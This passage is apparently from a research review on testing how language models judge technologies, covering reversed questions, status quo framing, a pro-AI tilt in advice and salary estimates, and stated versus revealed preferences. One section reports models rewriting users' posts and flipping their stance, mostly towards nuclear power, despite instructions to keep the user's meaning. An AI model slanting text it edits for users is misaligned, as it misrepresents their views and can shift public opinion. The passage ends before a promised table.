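Asking for the most beneficial technology and then for the most harmful one tests whether a model is judging goodness. A model that ranks by net effect should reverse its list, giving a τ of −1 between the two rankings. If AI tops both lists, the model may be ranking technologies by importance.

Two sets of paired choices can separate importance from goodness. Let Bᵢ be technology i's Bradley–Terry score when the question asks which option does more good on balance, and Hᵢ its score when the question asks which does more harm on balance. Suppose importance mᵢ raises both scores, while goodness gᵢ raises the first and lowers the second:

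Bᵢ = mᵢ + gᵢ  and  Hᵢ = mᵢ − gᵢ

Then gᵢ = (Bᵢ − Hᵢ)/2 and mᵢ = (Bᵢ + Hᵢ)/2. The scores below are invented, and all four columns average zero.

| | "More good" (B) | "More harm" (H) | Goodness (g) | Importance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Vaccines | 1.2 | −1.4 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Bicycles | −0.8 | −1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Social media | −2.0 | 1.2 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

AI comes first in both rankings, but its goodness is only just above average and slightly below that of bicycles. Someone who asked only the first question would have reported that the model considers AI the best of the four technologies.

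The questions need the words "on balance". In the second section's example, cars did more good than bicycles and also more harm, so a careful judge would put cars first on both lists if the questions were about gross effects.

Reversing a question can also reveal that a model tends to give the same answer regardless of what is asked. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked whether using a tool was a wise choice, and then whether it was unwise, a mistake or something to avoid. Seven models kept their leaning under all three reversed wordings. Four others, three of them from the Qwen3.5 family, reversed theirs because they mostly answered "no" to both the original and reversed questions. Such a model would appear to oppose nuclear power if asked whether it is good for society, and to support it if asked whether it is bad. Paraphrasing alone would have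 missed this, because five rewordings that kept the question's direction left the leaning unchanged in at least 15 of 16 models.

Other models lean towards "yes". *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) separates a model's default stance on a topic from its tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains. The arithmetic above makes the same separation for a yes-or-no question, with the tendency to agree in place of importance.

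Reversing a recommendation takes more care than reversing a verdict. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) compares "They should" with "They should not" for the same action and points out that agreeing with one implies rejecting the other, but the reverse doesn't hold. To be consistent, a model that agrees with "The country should build reactors" must reject "The country should not build reactors". But it can consistently reject both if it considers building reactors permissible and not required.

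### Answer formats and permission to decline

Findings differ on how much the answer format matters. *GYROval* (2026) reviews some studies in which cultural differences grew when models could answer freely, and others that found little difference between formats. In a newer study, *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios. It first chose one of three ways to handle emotions at work, then rated all three from 1 to 5. The links between personality and strategy were largely the same in both formats.

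A forced choice can make a model rank options that it would otherwise rate as equal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in different countries. It consistently valued lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but produced a hierarchy of countries on a four-point scale without one. The hierarchy may reflect a real but tiny preference, and the four-point result alone would not show how small it is.

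*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that adding a neutral option rarely shifted preferences by more than five percentage points. When models picked a side despite having that option, their choices were similar to those they made without it. This finding may differ from the one about the value of lives because the questions differ. "Equal" is the natural answer when comparing the value of lives and a reasonable one when comparing wind and solar, but it would be a strange answer when comparing vaccines and social media, so the neutral option should matter less there.

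*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses two such options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends", which is better than a single "neutral" option. "Equal Preference" supports a tie in the ranking. "Depends" may mean that the model would choose reactors for one country and solar panels for another, and recording a tie would hide that difference.

The position of the "unknown" option also needs to vary. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), reordering the options changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, but 7.8% of questions switched between an answer and "unknown". The overall rate can therefore look stable even though the model answers "unknown" for different technologies each time.

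### Which ways of asking help

In *Can Large Language Models Assess the Social Impact of Conspiracy Theories?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the format, the reasoning and the presentation on a task close to judging technologies. They asked eight models to rank 12 conspiracy theories, including the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips, by their potential harm to society. They compared the answers with a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults, treating more widely believed theories as having more impact. The table averages the published values of Kendall's τ for each group of models.

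| Way of asking | Three small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the whole list at once | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Reason step by step, then rank | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Score each theory from 1 to 100 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Compare two theories at a time | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Rank, criticise the ranking and revise it | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Debate, with another model as judge | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Five larger models took part, but only three of them did the last two tasks. Step-by-step reasoning, paired comparison and debate all beat asking for a list, but among the larger models the gaps between these three methods are too small to rank them. Paired comparison used about 18 times as much text as a direct ranking. Small models gained most from debate, although a larger model judged their debates, which may account for some of the gain. Self-criticism helped some models but moved Mixtral-8x22B further from the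 survey, lowering its score from −0.42 to −0.72.

The team then varied how the theories were presented. Models tended to give higher ranks to theories near the top of the list. Rewriting the theories in a casual tone shifted the small models' results most. Irrelevant background lowered accuracy, while relevant context raised it slightly. Paired comparison and step-by-step reasoning reduced these effects, and debates almost eliminated them. Agreement with the survey changed by no more than about 10%, but the rankings themselves may have changed more, because two rankings can be equally far from the survey and still differ greatly from each other.

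The original list also ordered the theories from most to least believed, so a model that favoured early items would have scored well for that reason alone. Some figures in the table may therefore be too high.

The same method can be used for technologies, by randomising the order, describing every technology in the same tone and at the same length, and preferring paired choices to a single list. The accuracy scores are a much weaker guide to how well models judge technologies. The survey counted believers, and a theory with few believers can still do great harm if some of them turn violent or refuse vaccines. A model that ranked harm perfectly might therefore score poorly. The task also left out benefits, which a verdict on a technology must weigh along with harms, and all eight models are now old.

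### Role and language

A model can favour its own view more when it advises a user than when it argues a case. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) covers six models and 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers. Each model first had to choose the answer it favoured. When asked for a persuasive argument, all six argued either side almost equally strongly. When the prompt described a user who had to make the decision and leaned one way, all six shifted towards their own answer, but by very different amounts. On public policy, some went along with the user almost completely, some held to their own position and some declined to take a side.

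A test in which models only write essays for and against nuclear power could therefore make six quite different models look equally neutral. Kunkel and colleagues found that models' environmental attitudes also changed with role, both when they assigned the model a persona and when the user stated an ideology.

Language can affect a model's answers more than its assigned role does. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a 2025 study by Helwe and colleagues in which changing the language moved models' positions on a political questionnaire about two and a half times as far as assigning them a different nationality did. Machine translation could account for some of the language effect.

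Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the 62-statement Political Compass questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, using the official translations. Changing the language reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models. The resulting Kendall's τ of 0.2 or 0 is close to what unrelated rankings would give, although some of the reversed pairs had nearly equal scores. The broad pattern held with new translations, but the wording affected the size of some shifts and occasionally their direction.

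The same review, however, describes a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting guides in five western European languages and found very few significant differences between languages. One exception was that models supported environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. None of these studies ranked technologies, but that exception suggests that verdicts on energy may be among the less stable.

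### The status quo as a frame

A question can also favour one side by presenting it as the status quo. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, October 2026) reported that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise keeping the status quo than changing it. The figure is an odds ratio from a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada.

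ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) uses 24 policy dilemmas about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration if that would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The team raised the percentage in each dilemma from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and wrote each version twice, once with the policy newly proposed and once with it already in place. This produced 4,800 prompts, and six chatbots gave 28,800 answers.

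The chatbots advised going ahead with 70% of existing policies and 34% of new ones. The odds are therefore 70 to 30 and 34 to 66, an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio of 7.5 is probably higher because it compares the two framings within each dilemma, while the overall percentages combine easy and hard dilemmas. If every answer took a clear side, the chatbots favoured the existing situation about twice as often as change (68% of cases against 32%).

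The bias can work for or against the climate. In the turbine example, the chatbot rejected the pause when it was presented as new, which preserved the emissions savings, but kept it when it was presented as existing policy, which lost some of them. Overall, the bias harms the climate because most of what exists today produces high emissions. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern, but advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

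Some of the effect could come from a tendency to answer "no". If the staffer asks whether to introduce the pause and then whether to repeal it, "no" preserves the status quo both times. Also asking whether to keep the pause would separate this tendency from a preference for the status quo, because "yes" would then preserve it.

People show the same bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a representative sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling lower when it was planned than when it was already in place. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), simulated people chose how to split a budget between highways and car safety. With every model tested, they favoured whichever split the prompt called current. More advanced models may still show this bias, since Bini, Cong and colleagues found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026)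 that answers to questions of preference become more like people's as models advance. They also found that telling models to decide rationally reduces biases.

"Should we keep nuclear power?" and "Should we adopt nuclear power?" are different prompts. Asking whether to keep a technology will tend to tilt a model's answers towards whatever is already in use, such as cars and coal, while asking whether to adopt one puts new technologies at a disadvantage. A comparison is fair only if every technology gets the same framing.

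### When a verdict should change

A model should sometimes change its verdict when a technology is already in use. A country that already has reactors has paid to build them, so keeping them can be right even if building new ones would be wrong. The Waterloo team ruled out this explanation by stating the same trade-off in both framings, but most everyday questions about existing technologies involve such costs. The team also found that the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users whose old car was electric. Some of that may be sensible, because these users probably have somewhere to charge a car.

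In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) sort changes to a question into four levels.

| Change | Example | If the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ask "nuclear or solar?" again | It has no support |
| Same decision, new form | "Solar or nuclear?" | It has no support |
| More specific case | "...for a country with long, dark winters?" | It holds only under some conditions |
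| Broader or related case | "...for heating as well as electricity?" | It holds for the original question but not beyond it |

Only the first two rows count as harmful instability. A switch from solar to nuclear in the third row is useful information and may mean the original question left out something the answer depends on. Vardi and Sedoc tested whether people could tell the levels apart, and for 23 of 24 sample changes, most raters chose the intended level. Recommendations that stayed the same across more levels also tended to be ones that people agreed on, although a constant bias would also stay the same across every level.

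Before seeing the results, the researcher has to decide whether each variation is a good reason for the verdict to change. Otherwise it is tempting to call every inconvenient change in the verdict a reasonable response to context.

Language is the hardest variation to classify. A question in French may come from France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and a model could take that into account. Experts disagree about whether it should. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports that 57% of American medical professionals wanted answers to adapt to the language of the question, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. A researcher can avoid the dispute by naming the same country in every version of the prompt. If the French and English verdicts still differ, the user's likely location doesn't explain the difference.

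## Testing advice and estimates for a tilt towards AI

A language model can give the same balanced answer to every version of "Is AI good for society?" and still put AI first whenever someone asks what to study. Post-training teaches models how to handle questions that obviously call for an opinion. "What are the top 5 fields to study right now?" doesn't mention AI, so the answer can show a leaning towards it without the model applying any rule about opinions. Researchers can also ask for estimates of what jobs pay and compare them with official records, which don't exist for how good AI is for society. They can then check whether the model's errors are larger for AI jobs than for others.

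Economists test employers for discrimination in much the same way. In a Swedish experiment, researchers sent employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names, so any difference in the replies came from the names. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) based their tests of language models on this design.

### How often models recommend AI

Trabelsi and colleagues wrote five questions on each of four subjects and worded each question five ways, making 100 prompts. Every prompt asked for a list of five, and none mentioned AI. Software then searched the 1,100 lists from the 11 models for explicit terms such as "AI", "machine learning" and "neural networks".

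| Subject | Lists that include AI | AI's average position when included |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41% | 1.32 |
| All four | 75% | 1.23 |

The share of five-item lists that include AI ranged from 57% for IBM's Granite 4.1 to 86% for Google's Gemma 4. When AI appears, it is usually at the top, whereas an item placed at random would have an average position of 3.

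The differences between subjects depend partly on the questions. Two of the five investment questions asked for sectors and themes, and AI is a natural answer to both. The others asked for asset classes, portfolio strategies and long-term investments, where "bonds" or "index funds" would fit better. If AI appeared in every list of sectors and themes and in no other investment list, it would appear in 40% of the investment lists, almost exactly the published figure. The 99% for startups probably overstates the models' tilt towards AI companies, because most of those prompts asked for software or product ideas, and an "AI-powered" bookkeeping tool counts as AI.

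The first version of the paper, from January 2026, called this result a bias. The current version calls it prominence, which is the better word because there is no standard for how often AI should appear. For example, if AI was the best subject to study in 2026, a perfect adviser would have put it first every time.

### Salaries

The second experiment has a benchmark. American employers who want to hire a foreign worker on an H-1B visa, which is for skilled jobs, must file an application that includes the job's title, location and wage. Trabelsi and colleagues took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs from these files and matched them on year, occupation, state, industry and official wage level. One of the models had sorted the titles into AI and non-AI, and a human expert agreed with it on 190 of 200. Each model then saw a job's title, occupation, city, industry and number of positions, and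 estimated the yearly salary. The error for each job is

error = 100 · (estimate − wage) / wage

The average error was 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the other jobs, a gap of 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 8.8). All 11 models overestimated AI jobs by more than the other jobs.

Matched jobs can still differ in other ways, such as the city. In a follow-up, the team swapped the titles in 495 pairs, so that each model estimated every job under both titles. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average, although the official wages of the AI jobs in these pairs were only about 2.7% higher.

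If a non-AI job has an official wage of $120,000 and the model overestimates it by 3.5%, its estimate is $124,200. An AI title raises that estimate by 10.2%, to about $136,900. If the title had raised it by only 2.7%, the estimate would have been about $127,600. By this standard, the model's estimate for the job with the AI title is about $9,300, or 7.3%, too high (1.102/1.027 ≈ 1.073).

The follow-up changes the whole job title, so it can't isolate the effect of the word "AI". Replacing "programmer analyst" with "senior machine learning engineer", for example, also raises the seniority.

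A bigger problem is that the benchmark is the prevailing wage, which the U.S. Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages* defines as the average for similar workers in the same occupation and area. An H-1B employer must pay at least this much, and more if its own similar staff earn more. If AI jobs actually paid 11.0% above the prevailing wage and the other jobs paid 3.5% above it, a model that got every salary exactly right would produce the same errors that the experiment found.

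The prevailing wage also can't show much of a premium for AI, because it depends mainly on occupation, area and skill level, and the team had already matched the jobs on occupation, state and wage level. The remaining differences are between cities in the same state and between the wage surveys that employers may choose from. The 2.7% is therefore small almost by design, and does not mean that AI workers earn only 2.7% more. The official figures may also differ noticeably from actual pay, since the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) has proposed recalculating them to better match what comparable American workers earn.

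With every other detail fixed, an AI title still raises these models' pay estimates. To find out whether it raises them too much, someone would have to repeat the comparison with the salaries employers actually offered.

### Degrees and certificates

The third experiment has a better benchmark, the number of degrees and certificates that American colleges awarded. Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI programmes with neighbouring ones, such as computer science and information security. They matched the programmes on year, level of award, region, type and size of college, and the previous year's awards. That produced 304 yearly results for AI programmes and 304 for the others. They gave the models the previous year's number and asked them to estimate the current one.

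About a third of the programmes awarded nothing in the year in question, and a percentage error is undefined when the true number is zero. The team therefore used

e = ln[(1 + ŷ) / (1 + y)]

where ŷ is the estimate and y the true number. A regression then gives β, the average amount by which e is higher for AI programmes than for matched ones, and 100 · (exp(β) − 1) turns it into a percentage. The result was 28% (95% interval 13% to 46%).

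Suppose an AI programme and a security programme each awarded 19 degrees, and a model estimates the security figure correctly. With the average tilt, its ratio for the AI programme is 1.28 instead of 1, so its estimate is 1.28 × 20 − 1, or about 25. In a small programme, the same ratio amounts to far fewer extra graduates. If nobody graduated, an estimate of one graduate doubles the ratio, so the 28% does not mean that models estimate 28% more graduates overall.

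New programmes account for part of the result. Among programmes with a record from the year before, the tilt fell to 15%, and the interval (0.3% to 31%) barely excludes zero. The tilt was also much larger in 2024 (54%) than in 2022 (18%) or 2023 (8%), and the figures for 2022 and 2023 are not distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that the models' estimates reflect the expansion of AI courses but predict that students will finish them sooner than they do.

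### Three tilts or one

A general preference for AI would explain all three results. If so, the models that recommend AI most often should also overestimate AI salaries and awards the most.

| Model | Lists that include AI | Extra error on AI salaries (percentage points) | Extra overestimation of AI awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |
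| Qwen3 235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |

The three columns of results don't rank the models consistently. Spearman's correlation is −0.16 between the first and second columns, −0.26 between the first and third, and 0.20 between the second and third. With 11 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, and the figures for awards are imprecise, so a weak common cause remains possible. But the table doesn't support ranking the models from "most pro-AI" to "least pro-AI". For example, Claude Sonnet 5 has by far the largest tilt on awards but an ordinary one on salaries.

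### AI inside the models

The January version of the paper had a different third experiment, on how models represent AI internally. Trabelsi and colleagues used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and phrases, from 12 models whose internals they could inspect. They measured how close the names of 14 academic fields were to positive phrases such as "The leading academic discipline", negative ones such as "The most disappointing academic discipline", and neutral ones.

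On average, "Artificial Intelligence" was the field closest to all three kinds of phrase. If the models only associated AI with success, it should have been close to the positive phrases and far from the negative ones. The team concluded that AI is unusually central to how the models represent academic fields, whether the context is praise or criticism, which could lead them to recommend it more often.

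A simpler possibility is that the measure partly reflects the form of a field's name rather than its meaning. The five fields nearest to AI were earth science, computer science and three branches of engineering, all of which have two-word names. The other eight, from archaeology to physics, have one-word names, and there was a clear gap between the two groups. The phrases also contain several words. Adding "robotics" and "art history" to the list would be a quick check.

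### A taste for AI-written text

Models also favour things that another model has described. Laurito and colleagues had five models write new descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each of which already had a description by a person. The same five models then chose between the human and the AI description of each item, with the two shown in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI description.

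| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and small or absent for films. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely explanation in some cases is a halo effect, in which the style of the text leads the model to judge the item more favorably.

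Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models might be responding to polished style or better writing rather than to AI authorship. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accepted that style could be the cause. On quality, they answered that they define the bias as how much more models prefer AI text than people do. If the AI descriptions were better, people should have preferred them too. This answer depends on the human comparison, which used only about six people per type of item.

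*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a newer analysis of the same data, supports the explanation from style. It tested whether each model favours its own writing in particular. After adjusting for how often the models as a group chose each writer's text, and how often each model chose AI text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the question, because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

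Picking an AI-written advert for a lawnmower doesn't show what a model thinks of AI as a technology. The result still matters for rankings of technologies because researchers often have a model write the descriptions. If a model wrote the paragraph on solar power and an engineer wrote the one on nuclear power, solar could rank higher because of the writing style.

### Where the tilt could come from

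The text that models learn from is an obvious possible cause of the tilt. People have written a great deal about AI as the future of work and business, and a model without web access has to answer questions about "right now" from text that may be a year or more old. Evidence on other habits suggests that pretraining can have lasting effects. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of different models and found that their cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors in reasoning or decisions, depended mainly on pretraining.

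Post-training can then strengthen a habit, though the closest evidence concerns brands. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compares the brands models give when asked to name one and when asked to recommend one, at each stage of training. Asking for a recommendation already shifted the answer in every pretrained model, and the shift grew during preference optimisation in all three training pipelines studied. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation hardly changed models' stances on contested questions, so it may affect advice more than opinions.

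The same study of brands suggests how this could happen without anyone favouring AI. In half of the preference pairs for the open model OLMo 3, the developers paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a much smaller model, and nobody judged which was better. If the large model recommends AI more often than the smaller one, training on these pairs would teach OLMo 3 to do the same.

Trabelsi and colleagues originally suspected that the post-training of commercial models in particular caused the tilt towards AI. In the January version, closed models such as GPT-5.1 put AI in 88% of their lists and open ones in 75%, and the closed models' tilt on salaries was more than twice as large. These differences have largely disappeared in the current results, where the four closed models average 78% and the seven open ones 74%, and the tilt on salaries is 7.0 points for the closed models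 and 7.8 for the open ones. Comparing closed and open models was never a clean test of post-training, because the open models go through it too.

Commercial interest is another possible cause, since the companies that train these models sell AI. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audits the narrower question of whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promote themselves when users ask which AI model to use. A model that did so would not necessarily favour the whole AI industry.

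Part of the tilt may be accurate. AI has grown quickly, so someone who asks for promising startup sectors should probably hear about it. Growth could also explain the gap in salaries if AI jobs pay further above the legal minimum than other jobs do. It can't directly explain the overestimated awards, because the true numbers already include any growth, but a model could exaggerate a real trend. For investment, *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) reports that the preferred stock market sector varies from model to model, with technology first for DeepSeek-V3.

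The most likely explanation is that models learn to associate AI with opportunity during pretraining, and preference optimisation makes that association more prominent in their advice. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for AI. Running the 100 prompts on an open model after each stage of training would take little compute and would show when the tilt appears. The title swap could also be repeated with other fashionable fields, such as biotechnology or quantum computing. If those titles raise salary estimates just as much, the models favour fashionable fields in general rather than AI in particular.

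### High pay and social good

Even a proven overestimate of AI salaries would be little evidence of whether a model considers AI good for society, because employers pay well for work that harms other people as well as for work that helps them. A model could overestimate AI pay by 11% and still put the risk of extinction at 10%, the median answer in Kauk's study.

In the weighted sum from the first section, pay is at most a small part of one estimate, the benefit to the people who do the work. We can't use it to infer the estimates for everyone else or any of the value weights. Advice has the same limitation, because "What should I study?" is about the user's interests. A model could recommend AI to a student because the jobs pay well, or because the field needs people who will make it safer.

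Estimates of social effects would come closer to a verdict on whether a technology does more good than harm. A researcher could ask a model how many cancers a screening program catches, describe the program as AI in half of the prompts and as a team of radiologists in the other half, and compare both sets of answers with trial results. The researcher could do the same for accidents with driverless and ordinary taxis. A model that overestimated the cancers caught by AI and underestimated the crashes of driverless taxis would favor AI in the estimates that a verdict depends on, though the test wouldn't show how the model weighs benefits against harms.

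## Checking stated opinions against choices

A language model that rates solar power 6 out of 7 and nuclear power 4 has stated a preference for solar. If it then gives most of a research budget to a nuclear project that is no better than the solar one, its choice reveals the opposite preference. Economists compare stated and revealed preferences because people's answers often don't predict what they do. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of house buyers who say they want larger plots and then buy smaller ones.

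A researcher can run the same check on a model by asking what it favours, giving it a task in a separate conversation where that preference should decide the outcome, and comparing the stated preference with the choice. Bush and colleagues' budget task and Yamani and colleagues' requirements task came close to this, but neither separated the effect of the options' merits from the effect of their names.

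### A paired test for technologies

Suppose a researcher asks the model to rate how good nuclear and solar power are for society. Then, in new conversations, the model divides 100 million euros of energy research money between a nuclear project and a solar project. The prompt states each project's cost, its chance of success and the emissions it would avoid. One project is somewhat stronger, and the researcher swaps the descriptions so that each technology has the stronger project in half of the prompts. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of euros.

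| | Nuclear | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear has the stronger project | 62 | 38 |
| Solar has the stronger project | 46 | 54 |
| Average | 54 | 46 |

The stronger project gets 58 million on average, 8 million more than an even split would give it, because of its merit. Calling a project "nuclear" shifts another 4 million to it. If this model had rated solar above nuclear, its rating would be inconsistent with its spending.

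A model can still infer things from the name that the descriptions leave out. It might expect nuclear projects to run late, for example, so the prompt should specify that the figures already allow for delays. Two technologies also give only one comparison. With ten, the researcher could correlate the ratings with each name's effect on the budget. Salary estimates like those in the previous section would not work as the second task, because they express a belief about pay, not a choice.

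Nobody seems to have run this test on a list of technologies. The closest study concerns algorithms.

### Algorithms and human experts

Bo and colleagues adapted two experiments on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to distrust a computer's predictions even when they are better than a person's. In mid-2024 they tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: GPT (3.5 Turbo and 4 Turbo), Llama 3, Llama 3.1, and Claude 3 (Haiku and Sonnet).

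For the stated preference, each model rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as flying a plane, diagnosing a disease and recommending music. The prompt didn't mention how well either had performed. All eight models rated the human higher on average. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for the larger Llama 3, and five models rated the human higher on every task. People in the original experiment favoured the human on 77% of tasks.

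The test of revealed preference used six of the tasks. Each model saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, and then had to bet 100 dollars on which would get the next prediction right. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert had the better record in half of the prompts, so a model that always bet on the better record would choose the expert and the algorithm equally often.

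When betting, the models favoured the algorithm over the human, choosing it about 70% of the time when predicting student performance or reoffending. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and made no clear choice in the rest. When the team replaced the human with a second algorithm, the models as a group had no consistent favourite, so the words "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the preference.

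The team's regression coefficients give the chance that a model chooses the better predictor in a typical task. The last two rows come from a rerun in January 2026.

| | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

In 2024, smaller models usually bet against a human with a far better record. To measure the mismatch between ratings and bets, Bo and colleagues divided the share of ratings that favoured the human by the share of bets on the human, using the tasks common to both parts. A ratio above 1 means that a model favoured humans more often in its ratings than in its bets. All eight models had ratios above 1, ranging from 1.3 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.5 for Claude 3 Haiku, with a median of 2.6.

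The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can trust doctors more than software in general and still bet on a program with an excellent record. But that doesn't explain betting on a program with a poor record.

The rerun used GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4, again in two sizes each, and the mismatch changed direction. All six models now rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict, although the average gap was close to zero for five of them. For example, if the algorithm leads by 5 points on 18 tasks and the human leads by 10 points on 9, the algorithm is rated higher twice as often but the average gap is zero. The models still favoured algorithms in their bets, but the effect was smaller and no longer quite distinguishable from chance (p = 0.06). The ratio was below 1 for all six, so the models now favour algorithms more in their ratings than in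 their bets.

This reversal is weaker evidence of inconsistency than the 2024 result. A model that always picks the predictor with the better record will bet on the algorithm exactly half the time, whatever its attitude to algorithms, so the ratio must fall below 1 if its ratings favour algorithms at all. The newer models read the records so well that the bet now mainly tests arithmetic. If both predictors had seven correct answers out of ten, the bet could reveal a preference.

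Neither task includes a question about whether AI is good for society. In 2024 the models also trusted an "expert algorithm" more than a plain "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" less, so even their stated attitude depended on the kind of software named in the prompt.

### Editing other people's posts

A model can also reveal a preference when it rewrites someone else's opinion. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve social media posts or turn short arguments into posts. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning, then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The change in score measured the slant the model had added.

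The team asked each model to state its opinion on each topic in a statement that began with "I believe that". Across five models and six topics, the correlation between the stated opinion and the added slant was 0.41, so stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in slant (0.41²). The 30 model-topic pairs are also weaker evidence than 30 independent pairs would be, because the models resembled one another on most topics.

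Atheism was an exception. The models expressed a positive opinion of it but tended to make posts about it more negative.

The 0.41 is based on six topics (abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump), none of which is a technology. Two technologies, nuclear energy and cloning, appear in the separate task of drafting posts from arguments. The table shows how often the draft took the opposite side from the argument, averaged over the nine models, with the range in brackets.

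| | Against becomes in favour | In favour becomes against |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 17% (9% to 29%) | 1.2% (0.2% to 1.9%) |
| Cloning | 5% (4% to 8%) | 4% (3% to 6%) |

All nine models turned arguments against nuclear energy into posts in favour of it far more often than the reverse. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only one that isn't an open model, did so in 11% of cases and did the reverse in 1.6%. The models showed no such imbalance on cloning. These results are some of the most direct evidence on how models treat a technology other than AI.

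One explanation is that the models prefer nuclear power. Another is that they write cheerful posts, which the software might score as supportive. Cheerfulness can't explain all the switches, though, because drafts about the death penalty mostly switched from in favour to against. Some switches may also be misreadings. One model turned a sarcastic post calling climate change a hoax into an appeal for climate action. People would need to read a sample of the nuclear drafts to find out how many really changed sides.

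Small slants could add up if many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a social network in which 60% of users had a model edit their posts about abortion. In some settings, average opinion moved almost nine times as far as a single round of editing would have moved it.

### Weights behind decisions

A choice, like a verdict, depends on both factual estimates and value weights. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses medical cases to separate the two. In one conversation, the model estimates the probability p that a patient is ill. In another, it diagnoses the patient as ill or healthy, or defers the decision.

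Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed illness. A diagnosis of "ill" has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and "healthy" has an expected cost of pM. Leaving deferral aside, "ill" is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed illness counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the model should diagnose illness whenever p is above 10%. Conversely, a model that switches at 10% is acting as if M were nine times F, whatever weights it states. Yamin and colleagues estimated these weights, and the weight on deferring, from many decisions, using a formula that allows for some randomness in the choices. They also asked the models to state their weights. The table shows how often each set of weights predicted the model's decision.

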